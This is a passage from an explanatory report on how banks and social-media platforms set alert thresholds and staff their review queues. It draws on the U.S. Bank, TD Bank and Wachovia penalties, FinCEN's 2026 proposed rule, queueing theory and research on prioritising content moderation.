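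Finally, someone who did not choose the threshold validates it by repeating the analysis, preferably on different months, and checking that all the relevant transactions reach the rule. Baer complained that changes that used to take weeks took months once examiners began to demand the same controls for these models as for models of bank capital, while criminals could buy the same software and study its rules. Bank of America's trouble, however, came from not acting on the results rather than from slow validation.

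Tuning cannot help with activity that no working rule covers. High-risk customers of Bank of America deposited tens of billions of dollars in negotiable instruments, a category that includes money orders, with effectively no monitoring. A table of past alerts would not have revealed this gap, because it contains only activity that a rule flagged.

### Why banks report too much, and also too little

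In the card examples, the loss L was the money a fraudster took. When a customer launders money, the bank loses nothing at first and may earn fees. Its loss comes later, if an examiner finds suspicious activity that the bank should have reported.

Let q be the chance that an examiner later objects to a decision not to file, F the cost of that objection to the bank, and c the extra cost of filing a SAR instead of closing the case. A bank that considers only its own costs will file whenever q × F > c. If filing costs $300 more than closing and an objection would cost $100,000 (both figures are invented), the bank will file when the chance of an objection is above 0.3 percent. Whether the customer is a criminal affects the decision only by changing q.

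The extra cost c may be very small, because closing a case also takes work. Baer thinks banks probably spend more time documenting why they did not file SARs than following up on the ones they did. He knew of no bank that regulators had punished for filing a spurious SAR. He says examiners see how many alerts and reports a bank produces but get no credit when it helps the police solve a case, so they push for more of both. If a rule that flags transfers above $1,000 to a risky country produces few alerts, they may tell the bank to lower the threshold to $250 or even zero. He compares the system to a police force that judges officers by the number of tickets they write. Baer was speaking for banks that would save money under lighter rules, and his account of examiners is an insider's description rather than a count, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

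Under the same formula, a bank also has a reason to report too little. A closed case leaves a file that an examiner can pull, while a transaction just under the threshold leaves no file, so q is much smaller for that transaction. A bank can therefore protect itself by reporting freely on the cases its investigators see, which can produce far too many trivial SARs. It can also save money by setting thresholds that keep other cases from reaching investigators, even if it misses a serious launderer. FinCEN found that Bank of America had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

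Law enforcement agencies mostly worry about getting too few reports. Industry groups have proposed raising the dollar amounts above which banks must report (currently $5,000 for suspicious transactions and $10,000 for cash). Doubling both would have cut SARs by 21 percent and cash reports by 65 percent in 2018, according to FinCEN analysis that GAO cites, and agencies told GAO they feared this would harm their investigations. Baer concedes that a report on a small sum sometimes supplies the last piece of information in a large case. But he argues that strictly enforcing jaywalking laws would also catch the occasional fugitive, and nobody would consider that a good use of the police.

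That answer is persuasive only if the bank gives the freed staff something better to do. Baer wants more of them in units that look for new ways to detect serious crime, which might well produce more valuable reports. A bank that cut the jobs instead would lose the small reports without gaining better ones. The Bank of America case suggests that regulators can't assume banks will reassign the staff this way.

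### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

FinCEN's proposed rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), published in the Federal Register on April 10, accepts much of the banks' complaint. It would require banks to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. FinCEN also says that no institution can in practice detect and report every illicit transaction. Under the rule, regulators could take major action against a bank with a properly established program only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry out that program.

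FinCEN says it wants programs to be effective, but it defines an effective program mostly by process. The bank must establish the required parts (risk-based policies and controls, independent testing, a responsible officer in the United States and staff training) and implement them "in all material respects". In an earlier consultation, FinCEN considered including in the definition whether the program gave the authorities highly useful information. In the new text, the usefulness of that information is one of the factors FinCEN's director would weigh before acting against a bank.

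Under the same list of factors, the director would consider whether the bank had done innovative work, such as using AI effectively, with "demonstrable outputs" showing that its program was effective, so just buying AI software would not be enough. A bank that experimented responsibly would face no additional risk of major action solely because it had used new technology. FinCEN also shares some of the banks' doubts about applying general model-risk guidance to this kind of monitoring.

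A bank could probably use such a rule to justify higher thresholds for low-risk customers if its risk assessment supported them. But FinCEN's examples of failure include monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions, and controls that lapse because resources have become inadequate. FinCEN also asks for comments on whether banks should have to document their monitoring rules and parameters, and whether boards or senior managers should have to approve individual settings. If the final rule required both, a board could not easily claim later that it had not known about a threshold.

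The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Comments closed on June 9, and the accounting firm BDO found that FinCEN had announced no target date for a final version. FinCEN wants the rule to take effect twelve months after it issues the final version. Three other banking regulators proposed matching rules in April. The Federal Reserve followed in July with a version that, according to BDO, omits the duty to consult FinCEN before major supervisory action.

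If the rule passes in this form, banks will want to show that a machine-learning model beats their old rules. Baer told the senators that AI would look for anomalies instead of known patterns and would be hard to evade. This was a forecast rather than a test result, and a launderer can avoid looking anomalous by making his café's accounts resemble those of other cafés.

A bank could compare a model with its old rules by running both on the same months of transactions and letting each raise, say, 1,000 alerts. Investigators would review the mixed alerts without knowing which system had produced each one. If 80 of the model's alerts ended in a suspicious activity report (SAR) and only 40 of the rules' alerts did, the model's alerts would have led to twice as many reports for the same number of reviews. Scoring the model against past SARs takes less work but puts it at a disadvantage, because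 the bank probably never investigated launderers whom only the model would have flagged, so those alerts count as false alarms.

Even the better test would count only suspicions. To count crimes, the bank would need the police to tell it what became of its reports, and Baer complained in 2018 that no such feedback existed.

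## Review capacity, rising volume and delay

Every alert takes someone time to review. If an organization adds alerts without adding reviewers, cases wait longer, and the wait can grow much faster than the workload.

The problem is most extreme on social media. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5 percent of uploads, according to a company release that Business Cafe reprinted as *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads. Reviewing each one for half a minute would take more than half a million full-time reviewers, so software has to decide nearly every case.

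### Jobs, queues and skills at Facebook

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that Facebook built to simulate its review operation. Each task of reviewing a piece of content is called a job, and it begins when a user reports a post or software flags one. If somebody reports a whole page, the system may split the report into separate jobs for individual posts. Two people who report the same post at different times create two jobs, so there can be more jobs than posts.

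A queue holds jobs of a similar kind, such as suspected hate speech from one region. Reviewers may take only jobs that match their skills, such as knowledge of a language. A reviewer can find a post harmless, act against it or pass it to a colleague. Some jobs come back, because a video may need to be checked again at intervals. Turnaround time is measured from when a job enters the queue to the final decision, and a service level agreement limits it.

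Call centers plan their staffing with formulas from queueing theory. Makhijani and colleagues say that Facebook breaks the assumptions behind these formulas because arrivals and staffing change over time, incoming work does not match what the staff can process, and nobody knows how severe a post is until someone reviews it. Their program instead replays past jobs with one thing changed, such as the number of reviewers. Even so, the simplest queueing formulas explain the program's most striking result.

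### Why the last few percent of capacity matter

Little's law states that the average number of cases in a system, N, equals the arrival rate, a, times the average time each case spends there, T:

N = a × T

If 200 posts arrive every hour and each spends half an hour in the system, there are 100 posts in it on average. This relationship, called Little's law, holds whatever order the reviewers work in, provided the queue isn't growing over the long run.

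Now suppose one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival and spends s on each, on average. Utilization, the share of her time that she spends on cases, is u = a × s. A new case finds N others ahead of it on average, waits s for each of them, and then takes s itself, so T = N × s + s. Replacing N with a × T gives T = u × T + s, and therefore

T = s / (1 − u)

This assumes that cases arrive at random moments. It also assumes that handling times vary so much that a half-finished case needs, on average, as long as a fresh one. If a review takes three minutes, the formula gives these times:

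| Utilization | Average time in the system |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 30 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour |
| 99% | 5 hours |

The delay occurs because cases arrive unevenly. A reviewer who has nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save that time for the twenty posts that arrive at eleven. The busier she is on average, the longer she needs to catch up after a burst.

Makhijani and colleagues simulate a change in which reviewers in Texas take over one queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines. The change adds 52 hours of work, or about 3 percent, while the Texas reviewers' available time stays at 1,660 hours. Utilization rises from 96.4 to 99.6 percent, and average turnaround rises from 189 to 1,343 seconds, about seven times as long. The single-reviewer formula predicts about eight times as long, because idle time falls from 59 hours to 7.

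Such a close match is partly luck. Facebook has many reviewers with overlapping skills, and with so little idle time, a small error in measuring it changes the prediction a lot. If 8 hours were idle instead of 7, the prediction would fall from 8.4 times to 7.4. Facebook also has trouble measuring productive time, which it estimates partly from whether a reviewer's mouse and keyboard are active. The hours in the example come from historical data, but the turnaround times come from the simulation, so the comparison is between two models. The paper also obscures the values on its charts to protect company information.

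Removing most of the 59 idle hours in the first set of figures would have increased the wait from three minutes to 22, although a manager might have thought those hours were wasted.

### When more cases arrive than leave

The formula doesn't apply once utilization reaches 100 percent, because the queue never settles at a stable length. In an invented example, 1,000 cases arrive every working day and the staff clear 900. After 250 working days, 25,000 cases are waiting, and a new case at the back of the line will wait about 28 working days.

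The reviewers are busy all year and clear 900 cases a day, so a manager who looks only at output will see no change. Average turnaround can also be misleading, because it counts only decided cases. If the reviewers always take the newest cases first, they can decide 900 of each day's 1,000 within hours and never decide the other 100. Turnaround will look excellent even though the same 25,000 cases are waiting. The manager needs to know how many cases are still open and how old they are.

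Published turnaround times have a similar weakness. In the first half of 2025, Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on notices of allegedly illegal content in the EU, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Meta measures the time to the first action on each notice. If a notice names two posts and Facebook acts on one after 24 hours and the other after seven days, Meta records 24 hours for that notice.

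A camera order stays in the warehouse while its payment is held for review, but a harmful post that stays up during the wait has often done most of its damage by the time a reviewer opens it. A five-week-old job may no longer be worth doing.

### What an overloaded organization can do

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organization has 1,000 cases a day and has to close a daily gap of 100 cases. Of the 1,000 cases, 80 are truly bad. The 100 cases with the highest scores include 50 of the bad ones, and the 100 with the lowest scores include two. Reviewers miss 5 percent of the bad cases they see.

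| Response | How it closes the gap | What happens to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | 11% more reviewers clear 100 more cases a day | Nothing lost, once the new staff know the work |
| Raise the threshold | The 100 lowest-scoring cases never enter the queue | Two bad cases a day go through |
| Spend less time per case | Each review takes a tenth less time | Four more bad cases go through if haste doubles the miss rate |
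| Reorder the queue | It doesn't; it only changes which 100 wait | Two bad cases wait if the order follows the scores, more if it doesn't |
| Let cases expire | 100 cases leave the queue undecided | Eight bad cases go through if expiry ignores the scores |
| Automate more | Software removes the 100 highest-scoring cases | All 50 bad ones go, along with 50 harmless ones |

Hiring 11 percent more people would only stop the backlog from growing. To clear the 25,000 cases within another 250 days, the organization would need 22 percent more people, and it would have to find and train them while the queue was still growing.

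Raising the threshold and letting cases expire both leave 100 cases a day unread, but expiry misses four times as many bad ones. Managers may still prefer expiry, because somebody has to approve a new threshold, while cases expire without anyone's approval. Shorter reviews are equally easy to overlook because they look like a gain in productivity.

An organization can also shrink the queue by changing what counts as a violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes steps to allow more speech and "more targeted deployment of automated systems" to reduce mistakes. Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025 after policy changes, according to a Digitalt Ansvar study cited in the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. Meta gave free speech and accuracy as its reasons, not overload, but narrower rules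 reduce the work whatever the reason. Readers cannot tell from the drop alone how much of the lost moderation was mistaken.

### Which post comes first

When reviewers can't read everything, the order of the queue determines what they miss. Meta ranks content by severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. Posts about suicide or terrorism move up because they could cause harm offline, and fast-spreading posts move up because many people are about to see them.

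Makhijani and colleagues give some example formulas. One of them gives extra weight to posts on three topics (civic matters, health and Covid-19):

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁ × p₁, w₂ × p₂, w₃ × p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the software's estimated probabilities that the post is about each topic, and the w's are weights that Facebook chooses. With a weight of 4, a post that is certainly about health comes before an ordinary post with three times as many predicted views, but after one with five times as many. In the simulation, a weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of the three topics, and overall coverage fell only modestly. This formula leaves out severity, so a death threat that only its target will read would rank near the bottom.

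Another formula deals with urgent reports. It scores each job by adding two numbers, the probability that the job will escalate and a waiting term that grows with the time the job has waited. If the waiting term is too small, some ordinary jobs miss their deadline, and if it is too large, urgent jobs wait behind old ones.

Facebook also has to choose between queues. If reviewers always take the highest-ranked queue that matches their skills, a lower-ranked queue may never get a reviewer. The alternative is to give each group of queues a fixed share of the work. Makhijani and colleagues compared the two methods on 51 simulated queues in three groups. Strict ranking prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, because nearly all of them worked on the first group, which was valuable. With more reviewers, a 60–40 split did better, because strict ranking put the second group ahead of a more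 valuable third group.

### Letting the queue set the threshold

A fixed threshold sends the same kinds of posts to review whether there are a thousand reviewers on duty or ten. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from deciding without one exceeds the delay it would impose on other posts. It works in five steps:

1. A post arrives. The software keeps it if posts of its type do more good than harm on average, and otherwise removes it. That outcome stands unless a reviewer reverses it.
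2. The software estimates the expected loss without a review, as before: the hourly loss from the automatic decision times the hours for which people will see the post.
3. It multiplies the loss by a constant, β, to make it comparable with a number of waiting posts.
4. It counts the posts of the same type already in the queue. This count stands in for the delay that one more post would cause.
5. It sends the post to review if the result of step 3 is at least as large as the count in step 4.

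When a reviewer becomes free, the software multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the reviewing speed for that type. It then gives the reviewer the oldest post of the type with the highest result.

In the earlier example, the software lost 0.5 on each mildly rude or useful post and 4 on each joke that might be a threat. Suppose these are hourly losses and people see each post for 50 hours, so the total losses are 25 and 200. With two types and 50 hours, Lykouris and Weng would set β to 1/√(2 × 50), or 0.1. The rule sends a rude post to review only if at most two of its type are waiting, and a possible threat only if at most 20 are. The queue therefore holds at most three rude posts and 21 possible threats. Reviewers see both types on a quiet night, but during a surge the software decides most of the rude posts on its own.

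Lykouris and Weng compare the rule with an ideal planner who has the same reviewers, knows in advance what will arrive, and suffers no harm from delay to the posts he sends to review. They prove that the rule's average loss per period exceeds the planner's by at most a constant times

w × √(K × ℓ) + K

where K is the number of types, ℓ is the longest time for which people see a post, and w is the length of the periods within which the planner has to balance his reviews against his staff's capacity. The square root is the important part. If posts stay visible for four times as long, the first term only doubles.

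Simpler policies can do much worse. In one of the paper's examples, a post arrives every period and the only reviewer needs two periods per post on average. If the platform reviews nothing, its excess loss grows in proportion to ℓ. The same happens if it tries to review everything, because the queue gets so long that most posts reach the end of their lifetime before anyone reviews them. A fixed threshold can be as bad as reviewing nothing, since a run of posts may all fall on the wrong side of it. Lykouris and Weng also show that in some settings no deterministic rule with fixed behavior can improve on square-root growth.

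Many harmful posts could stay up even when the theorem holds, because the ideal planner also leaves posts unreviewed when staff run out, and the unspecified constant could be large. The proof assumes that the platform already knows how harm varies within each type of post. A later version of the rule estimates this from reviewers' verdicts, with some extra reviews made for that purpose. The proof also assumes that a post does the same amount of harm each hour throughout its life, although real posts often get most of their views early.

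The most important assumption is that reviewers are always right. If they missed a fifth of the threats and removed 5 percent of the harmless jokes, reviewing a post of that type would save 2.75 per hour instead of 4, and the rule should stop sending more once about 14 are waiting, not 21. A platform could measure these error rates and adjust the rule. Allowing for reviewers who make more mistakes as the queue grows would be harder, because the value of a review would then depend on the length of the queue.

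### Moderators and automated decisions in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation but does not specify how many moderators they must employ. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, confirmed that the Act has no specific rules on resources. Platforms must enforce their own rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner".

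Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 shows how unevenly automation divides the work:

| Posts and other user content removed in the EU | Removals | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
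| All, including other types | 23.8 million | 81% |

Without spam, the automated share falls from 81 to 66 percent. People still make most removals for bullying and incitement, where the meaning of a post often depends on who is talking to whom.

Meta lists 7,932 reviewers for official EU languages on Facebook and Instagram, but 5,199 of them work in Spanish or Portuguese, in teams that also cover other continents. About 4,600 more reviewers worldwide handle content that doesn't require a particular language, such as nudity. There are three reviewers for Estonian, three for Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Three people who each work 40 hours a week can cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours, even if their shifts never overlap. A threat written in Estonian may therefore wait for hours if it is posted when none of the three is working, even if reviewers of other languages are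 idle.

Automation also creates work because people appeal its decisions. Facebook users in the EU filed 2.25 million complaints about removed content in those six months, and Facebook restored 786,034 items. Some complaints concerned older removals, so these figures give only a rough success rate. Meta later reversed 4.1 percent of all automated actions on Facebook and Instagram, but the rate for Facebook posts ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese. Meta points out that some posts are restored even though removing them wasn't a mistake, and that some mistaken removals are never reversed.

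Even a small error rate can mean many errors when volume is high. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Since people posted hundreds of billions of items, there could be more than 100 million wrongful removals within that limit. The same page mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Until somebody fixes it, a software fault can affect every post the software handles, not just the cases assigned to one careless reviewer.

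*Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of moderation decisions reported under the act, found that automation was associated with faster enforcement and that manual moderation often involved longer delays. This is a correlation, and platforms probably give human moderators the harder posts, which would take longer whoever decided them.

TikTok cut the number of its EU moderators by 41 percent in two years, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024) to 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Social Media Today). Euronews also reported that the 2024 total was slightly higher than at the end of 2023, although the number for English, French and German had already fallen. TikTok's monthly EU users rose from 135.9 million in October 2023 (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*) to 189 million, so the number of users per moderator rose from about 22,000 at the end of 2023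 to about 51,000 in 2026.

TikTok's removal figures don't clearly show how the workload has changed. The company removed 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), and about 112 million in the second half. Mobile Marketing Reads notes that the later total includes comments for the first time, which may account for much of the fourfold rise. Platforms began using a common reporting format only in February 2026, according to the European Commission.

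In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items, 94.1 percent of them without human review. Moderators removed the other six million or so, about 13 per moderator per working day. They must have reviewed far more than that, because this figure excludes everything they looked at and decided to keep. It therefore doesn't show whether a moderator reviewed 50 items a day carefully or 1,000 in a hurry.

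## Capped and unread alerts at banks, and the penalties

An overloaded platform can raise its threshold or let old posts expire, but American banks have less freedom because the law requires them to report suspicious transactions. Regulators have penalized several banks for keeping their queues short by leaving potentially suspicious transactions unexamined.

A bank can avoid investigating a customer in three ways. Suppose the café owner really is laundering money. Her bank might suppress the alert about her, for instance because its software raises only 500 alerts a month and 500 other customers have higher scores. It might raise the alert but leave it unread. Or it might never give her a score, because she has switched from cash to checks and the software doesn't monitor checks. By the government's account, U.S. Bank did all three, but suppressed alerts explain most of the reports it is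 known to have failed to file.

### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

U.S. Bank began using a monitoring program called Searchspace in 2004. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes two parts of it. One scored each month's transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. On the vendor's advice, the bank set a fixed number of these alerts per month. That number peaked at 1,500 in 2004 and had fallen to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The other part ran 22 rules, and the bank capped alerts from the six that produced the most.

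When a bank caps the number of alerts, nobody decides what score is suspicious, because the cutoff depends on how other accounts score. Suppose (with invented figures) that the software flags the 500 highest-scoring accounts each month, and that the lowest of them typically scores 70. The next month, a criminal ring opens 200 accounts that all score above 90. The software still raises only 500 alerts, so 200 accounts that would have been flagged a month earlier are not, and the cutoff rises to perhaps 76.

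Once an account triggered an alert under one of the 22 rules, the bank also blocked it from triggering another for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became and even if the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). This saves investigators from reading about the same deposits twice, but it also blocks new alerts on an account just after it has looked suspicious. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites a review of three of the 22 rules, which found that the 90-day block had suppressed about 6,900 "productive" alerts; the Justice Department puts the number at 6,000.

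Under Lykouris and Weng's rule for content moderation, the number of reviewers also determines which cases get reviewed, which makes sense if that number is fixed. But U.S. Bank could have hired more people. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, when the bank had over $340 billion in assets, FinCEN counted 30 investigators and the Justice Department counted 32. The bank paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired some of them away.

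In December 2009 the officer in charge of the program wrote to the bank's chief compliance officer that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". He expected alerts to rise by 47 percent and law enforcement inquiries by 123 percent. He wrote again in April 2010 and asked to discuss adding staff. The chief compliance officer instead set the amount of monitoring to match the existing staff. FinCEN concluded that the bank kept the caps because they allowed it to employ fewer people.

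### The tests that the bank stopped

From 2007 the bank ran below-the-line tests, in which investigators reviewed a sample of cases that had fallen just short of the caps on the 22 rules. In November 2011 the staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50 percent of the sampled transactions had led to a SAR. (The U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of 30 to 80 percent.)

That rate is far higher than in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, where large banks filed about one SAR for every 25 above-threshold alerts they reviewed. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, but that could explain only part of the gap. If a bank reviews its most suspicious cases first and half of the next ones would still lead to a report, it has stopped much too early.

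Some employees wanted to review more alerts, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The 2009 memo had warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to work more alerts. FinCEN concluded that the bank ended the tests because they kept revealing a problem it wasn't fixing.

The caps lasted another two years, partly because few people outside the department knew about them. When new officials took over the program in 2012, their predecessors told them that the bank's regulator knew about the caps and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013 employees prepared slides for the chief executive that listed the caps as a possible cause of missed reports and fines, but the chief compliance officer removed the references. The manager of Searchspace wrote the program's validation reports himself and got a colleague to sign them, after assuring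 the colleague that by signing he was not claiming to have validated anything.

Questions from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, led the bank's chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers in June 2014. The bank then began to lift the caps.

### What the caps had hidden

The bank later reviewed several six-month periods without the old alert limits. The review, which also covered high-risk customers and a money-transfer service, produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late suspicious activity reports on about $719 million of transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, or 72 percent, to suppressed alerts.

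About one new alert in 11 led to a report. That share was much lower than in the tests, probably because the tests sampled only the cases nearest the caps, while the look-back went further down the list. It was still more than twice the average in the Bank Policy Institute's survey.

The cap on the bank's scoring tool looks less damaging than its other caps. A consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the tool's limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of 500. That is 17 reports a month from 500 extra alerts, or 3.4 percent, which is close to the surveyed banks' average, and a manager could have defended the lower limit on that figure alone. But the consultant also sampled 97 accounts that had fallen below the limit, and 21 of them showed activity for which he could find no reasonable explanation. The caps on the rules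 are harder to defend because the bank had its own tests of them.

The effect of the missing reports is hard to judge. If the police had followed up the 2,121 late SARs at the 4 percent rate in the same survey, about 85 would have led to an inquiry. FinCEN says some of the late reports described troubling potential crimes. The look-back covered only part of the time the caps were in place.

### Wachovia and the earlier warnings

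U.S. Bank had clear notice that it should not fit its monitoring to the size of its staff. The OCC had warned it several times, and in March 2010 regulators penalized another large bank, Wachovia, partly for the same practice. The OCC (2010) listed "emphasis on staffing considerations when setting alert parameters" among Wachovia's failings.

Most of Wachovia's violations dated from 2005 to 2007. The bank had handled nearly $14 billion in cash for currency-exchange houses and other foreign customers without adequate controls, according to the OCC's *Consent Order for a Civil Money Penalty* (2010). More than $10 billion of it came from Mexico. After a voluntary look-back, Wachovia filed over 4,300 SARs, many of them late. Some of the missing reports must have had causes other than the alert settings, because the bank had also left gaps in its monitoring. Wachovia paid a $50 million penalty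 and forfeited $110 million, the OCC (2010) announced. U.S. Bank stopped its tests two years later.

In February 2018 FinCEN fined U.S. Bank $185 million, the OCC fined it another $75 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million. These amounts overlap. According to FinCEN, the bank paid only $70 million of the FinCEN penalty separately to the Treasury, and payments to the Justice Department covered the rest. Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* puts the total at more than $613 million.

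In 2020 FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's chief operational risk officer until June 2014. FinCEN says he received the warnings about overstretched staff and did not do enough about them. Shareholders ultimately bear a fine on a bank, so a personal penalty probably gives a compliance executive a stronger reason to ask for more investigators.

### Alerts that nobody read

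U.S. Bank did not read all the alerts it allowed its software to raise. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that the software had flagged over 57,000 customers, a count that may include duplicates, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The record of unread alerts is fuller for TD Bank, the tenth-largest American bank and a subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank. In 2016 the head of its investigations unit reported that the unit was more than a dozen people short, but recommended waiting to hire. By 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were overdue, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), and the bank was handling fewer than 60 percent of alerts within its own time limits. It left thousands uninvestigated for almost a year.

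When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019, the head of the program responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank also paid for overtime and contractors, whose work its employees called "shoddy", and belatedly hired more permanent staff. It cleared the backlog in 2020.

Work then piled up at the account-closure stage, as investigators clearing the old alerts found more customers whose accounts the bank needed to close. Until about the summer of 2019, one person on the responsible team reviewed all requests to close retail accounts. In 2018, nearly 1,000 requests had passed the bank's 35-day limit. In October 2018, investigators asked to close the accounts of a brokerage firm with over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity, but the firm could use them without restriction until July 2019. Between 2018 and 2021,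 customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion.

Money kept moving through the account until somebody closed it, so the delay that mattered ran from the first suspicious payment to the closure. A shorter alert queue reduced only part of that delay, but a manager who looked only at the queue in 2020 would have thought the problem was solved.

Banks can also be penalized for reviewing alerts too hastily. FinCEN fined one bank $8 million and the OCC fined it $1 million after its analysts failed to give alerts adequate time and attention, partly because the bank had too few staff, according to The WBK Firm's *FINCEN and OCC Announce Civil Money Penalties Against Bank*.

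### Payments that never got a score

TD Bank's largest failure was leaving many transactions out of its monitoring system. When the bank installed the system in 2008, it used some of the vendor's standard rules without asking whether they suited its business. The system left out 98 percent of domestic automated transfers, which include wages and bill payments. It also left out nearly all checks and similar instruments and about half of other funds transfers. In 2023 alone, the bank processed several trillion dollars in unmonitored transactions.

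The trillions are the total the bank failed to examine, and most of that money was surely legitimate. According to FinCEN, the bank willfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The true figure is probably higher, since the settlement requires a further search of past transactions.

Employees had proposed a rule for domestic transfers in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 found that the bank had "no active ACH monitoring" for these transfers, which are carried by the ACH network. Later assessments wrongly reported that the system covered them, because it covered the small share of ACH transfers that went abroad and nobody checked which types of transaction reached the rules.

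Some rules also catch almost nothing. TD Bank monitored Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, with rules designed for wire transfers. One rule raised an alert if an account received at least $10,000 within five business days, but Zelle limited users to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. A single sender using only Zelle would have had to send the full 30-day limit within five business days to trigger it. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from such rules, yet it cited them to a regulator as examples of its Zelle monitoring.

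Some gaps began as temporary measures. In 2011, managers "paused" a rule about large cash deposits in business accounts, and it stayed off for at least ten years. As a result, the bank missed over 150 alerts on one group of customers who claimed to be precious-metals dealers.

In other cases the bank left gaps in its monitoring open to avoid more alerts, which makes missing coverage hard to distinguish from suppression. Its auditors found in 2018 that the monitoring rules omitted some countries the bank itself considered high-risk. Managers then approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms, so staff could remove a country from the list but not add one. Adding all the missing countries to the rules for cash machines would have increased alerts from those rules by more than 250 percent.

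The bank was also replacing its monitoring system, and from August 2023 executives saw presentations showing how much more the new system would cover. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many compliance staff to handle the resulting alerts. According to FinCEN, it did nothing to reduce the risk until a regulator discovered the gaps.

### What the banks admitted

In its *Consent Order* (2024), the OCC also faulted Bank of America's thresholds and the resources the bank gave to investigations, two years before the October 2026 penalties.

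| Bank | Main failures with alerts | Consequences | What the bank admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia, 2010 | Set alerts partly according to staffing; left monitoring gaps | $160 million in the OCC penalty and forfeiture | Neither admitted nor denied the regulators' findings |
| U.S. Bank, 2018 | Capped alerts; left some unread; did not monitor some money transfers | Over $613 million across agencies | Its parent admitted willful failures to run an effective program and report suspicious transactions |
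| TD Bank, 2024 | Left trillions of dollars a year unmonitored; let alerts pile up | $1.3 billion to FinCEN, plus other settlements and a limit on growth | Admitted a willful failure to run an adequate program, and the facts in its plea agreements |
| Bank of America, 2024 | Set unsuitable thresholds; had too few resources for investigations | An order to make repairs; penalties in 2026 | Neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings |

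The penalties were for several failures combined, so the amounts don't show how much was for each one. U.S. Bank's penalty, for example, also covered about 5,000 inaccurate reports on cash transactions, and TD Bank's covered help that employees had given to launderers.

TD Bank admitted the facts in FinCEN's order only where they also appeared in its plea agreements with the Justice Department, and it neither admitted nor denied the rest. It made no admission about the findings in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) against it. In FinCEN's civil cases, the government can establish that a violation was "willful" by showing only reckless disregard or willful blindness. It does not have to prove that anybody at the bank knew about a particular crime or wanted to help a criminal.

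The limit on growth may have hurt TD Bank more than a fine of similar size. Its two American banks may not let their combined assets rise above their September 30, 2024 level until they carry out the OCC's order. If they miss the order's deadline, the OCC can make them reduce those assets by up to 7 percent. Understaffed monitoring had allowed TD Bank to grow cheaply, and the limit takes away that advantage.

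### Why suppressed alerts are harder to find

Examiners can count unread alerts and see how long they have gone unread. Suppressed alerts, like transactions just under a threshold, leave no file unless the bank tests for them, so a short-staffed bank has a reason to prefer capping alerts to having a backlog.

TD Bank's history fits this explanation. Regular reports to the board showed the alert backlog in "red" from 2016 to 2019, and the bank, though slow to respond, had cleared it by 2020. The bank had also known since at least 2012 that it did not monitor domestic transfers, but that gap was still open in 2023. FinCEN found no evidence that anyone told the board about the gap until late in the period. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the bank had also frozen changes to its old monitoring system, which made the gap harder to close.

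Enforcement cases cannot show how common either failure is. Regulators choose which banks to pursue, and they can build a stronger case against a bank that has left evidence. Much of the case against U.S. Bank came from its own memos and tests. If the bank had never tested below its caps, FinCEN would have had no 50 percent figure to cite. Other banks may have drawn the wrong lesson from this and avoided testing. In December 2012, U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer reprimanded a colleague for putting concerns about unmonitored money transfers in an email.

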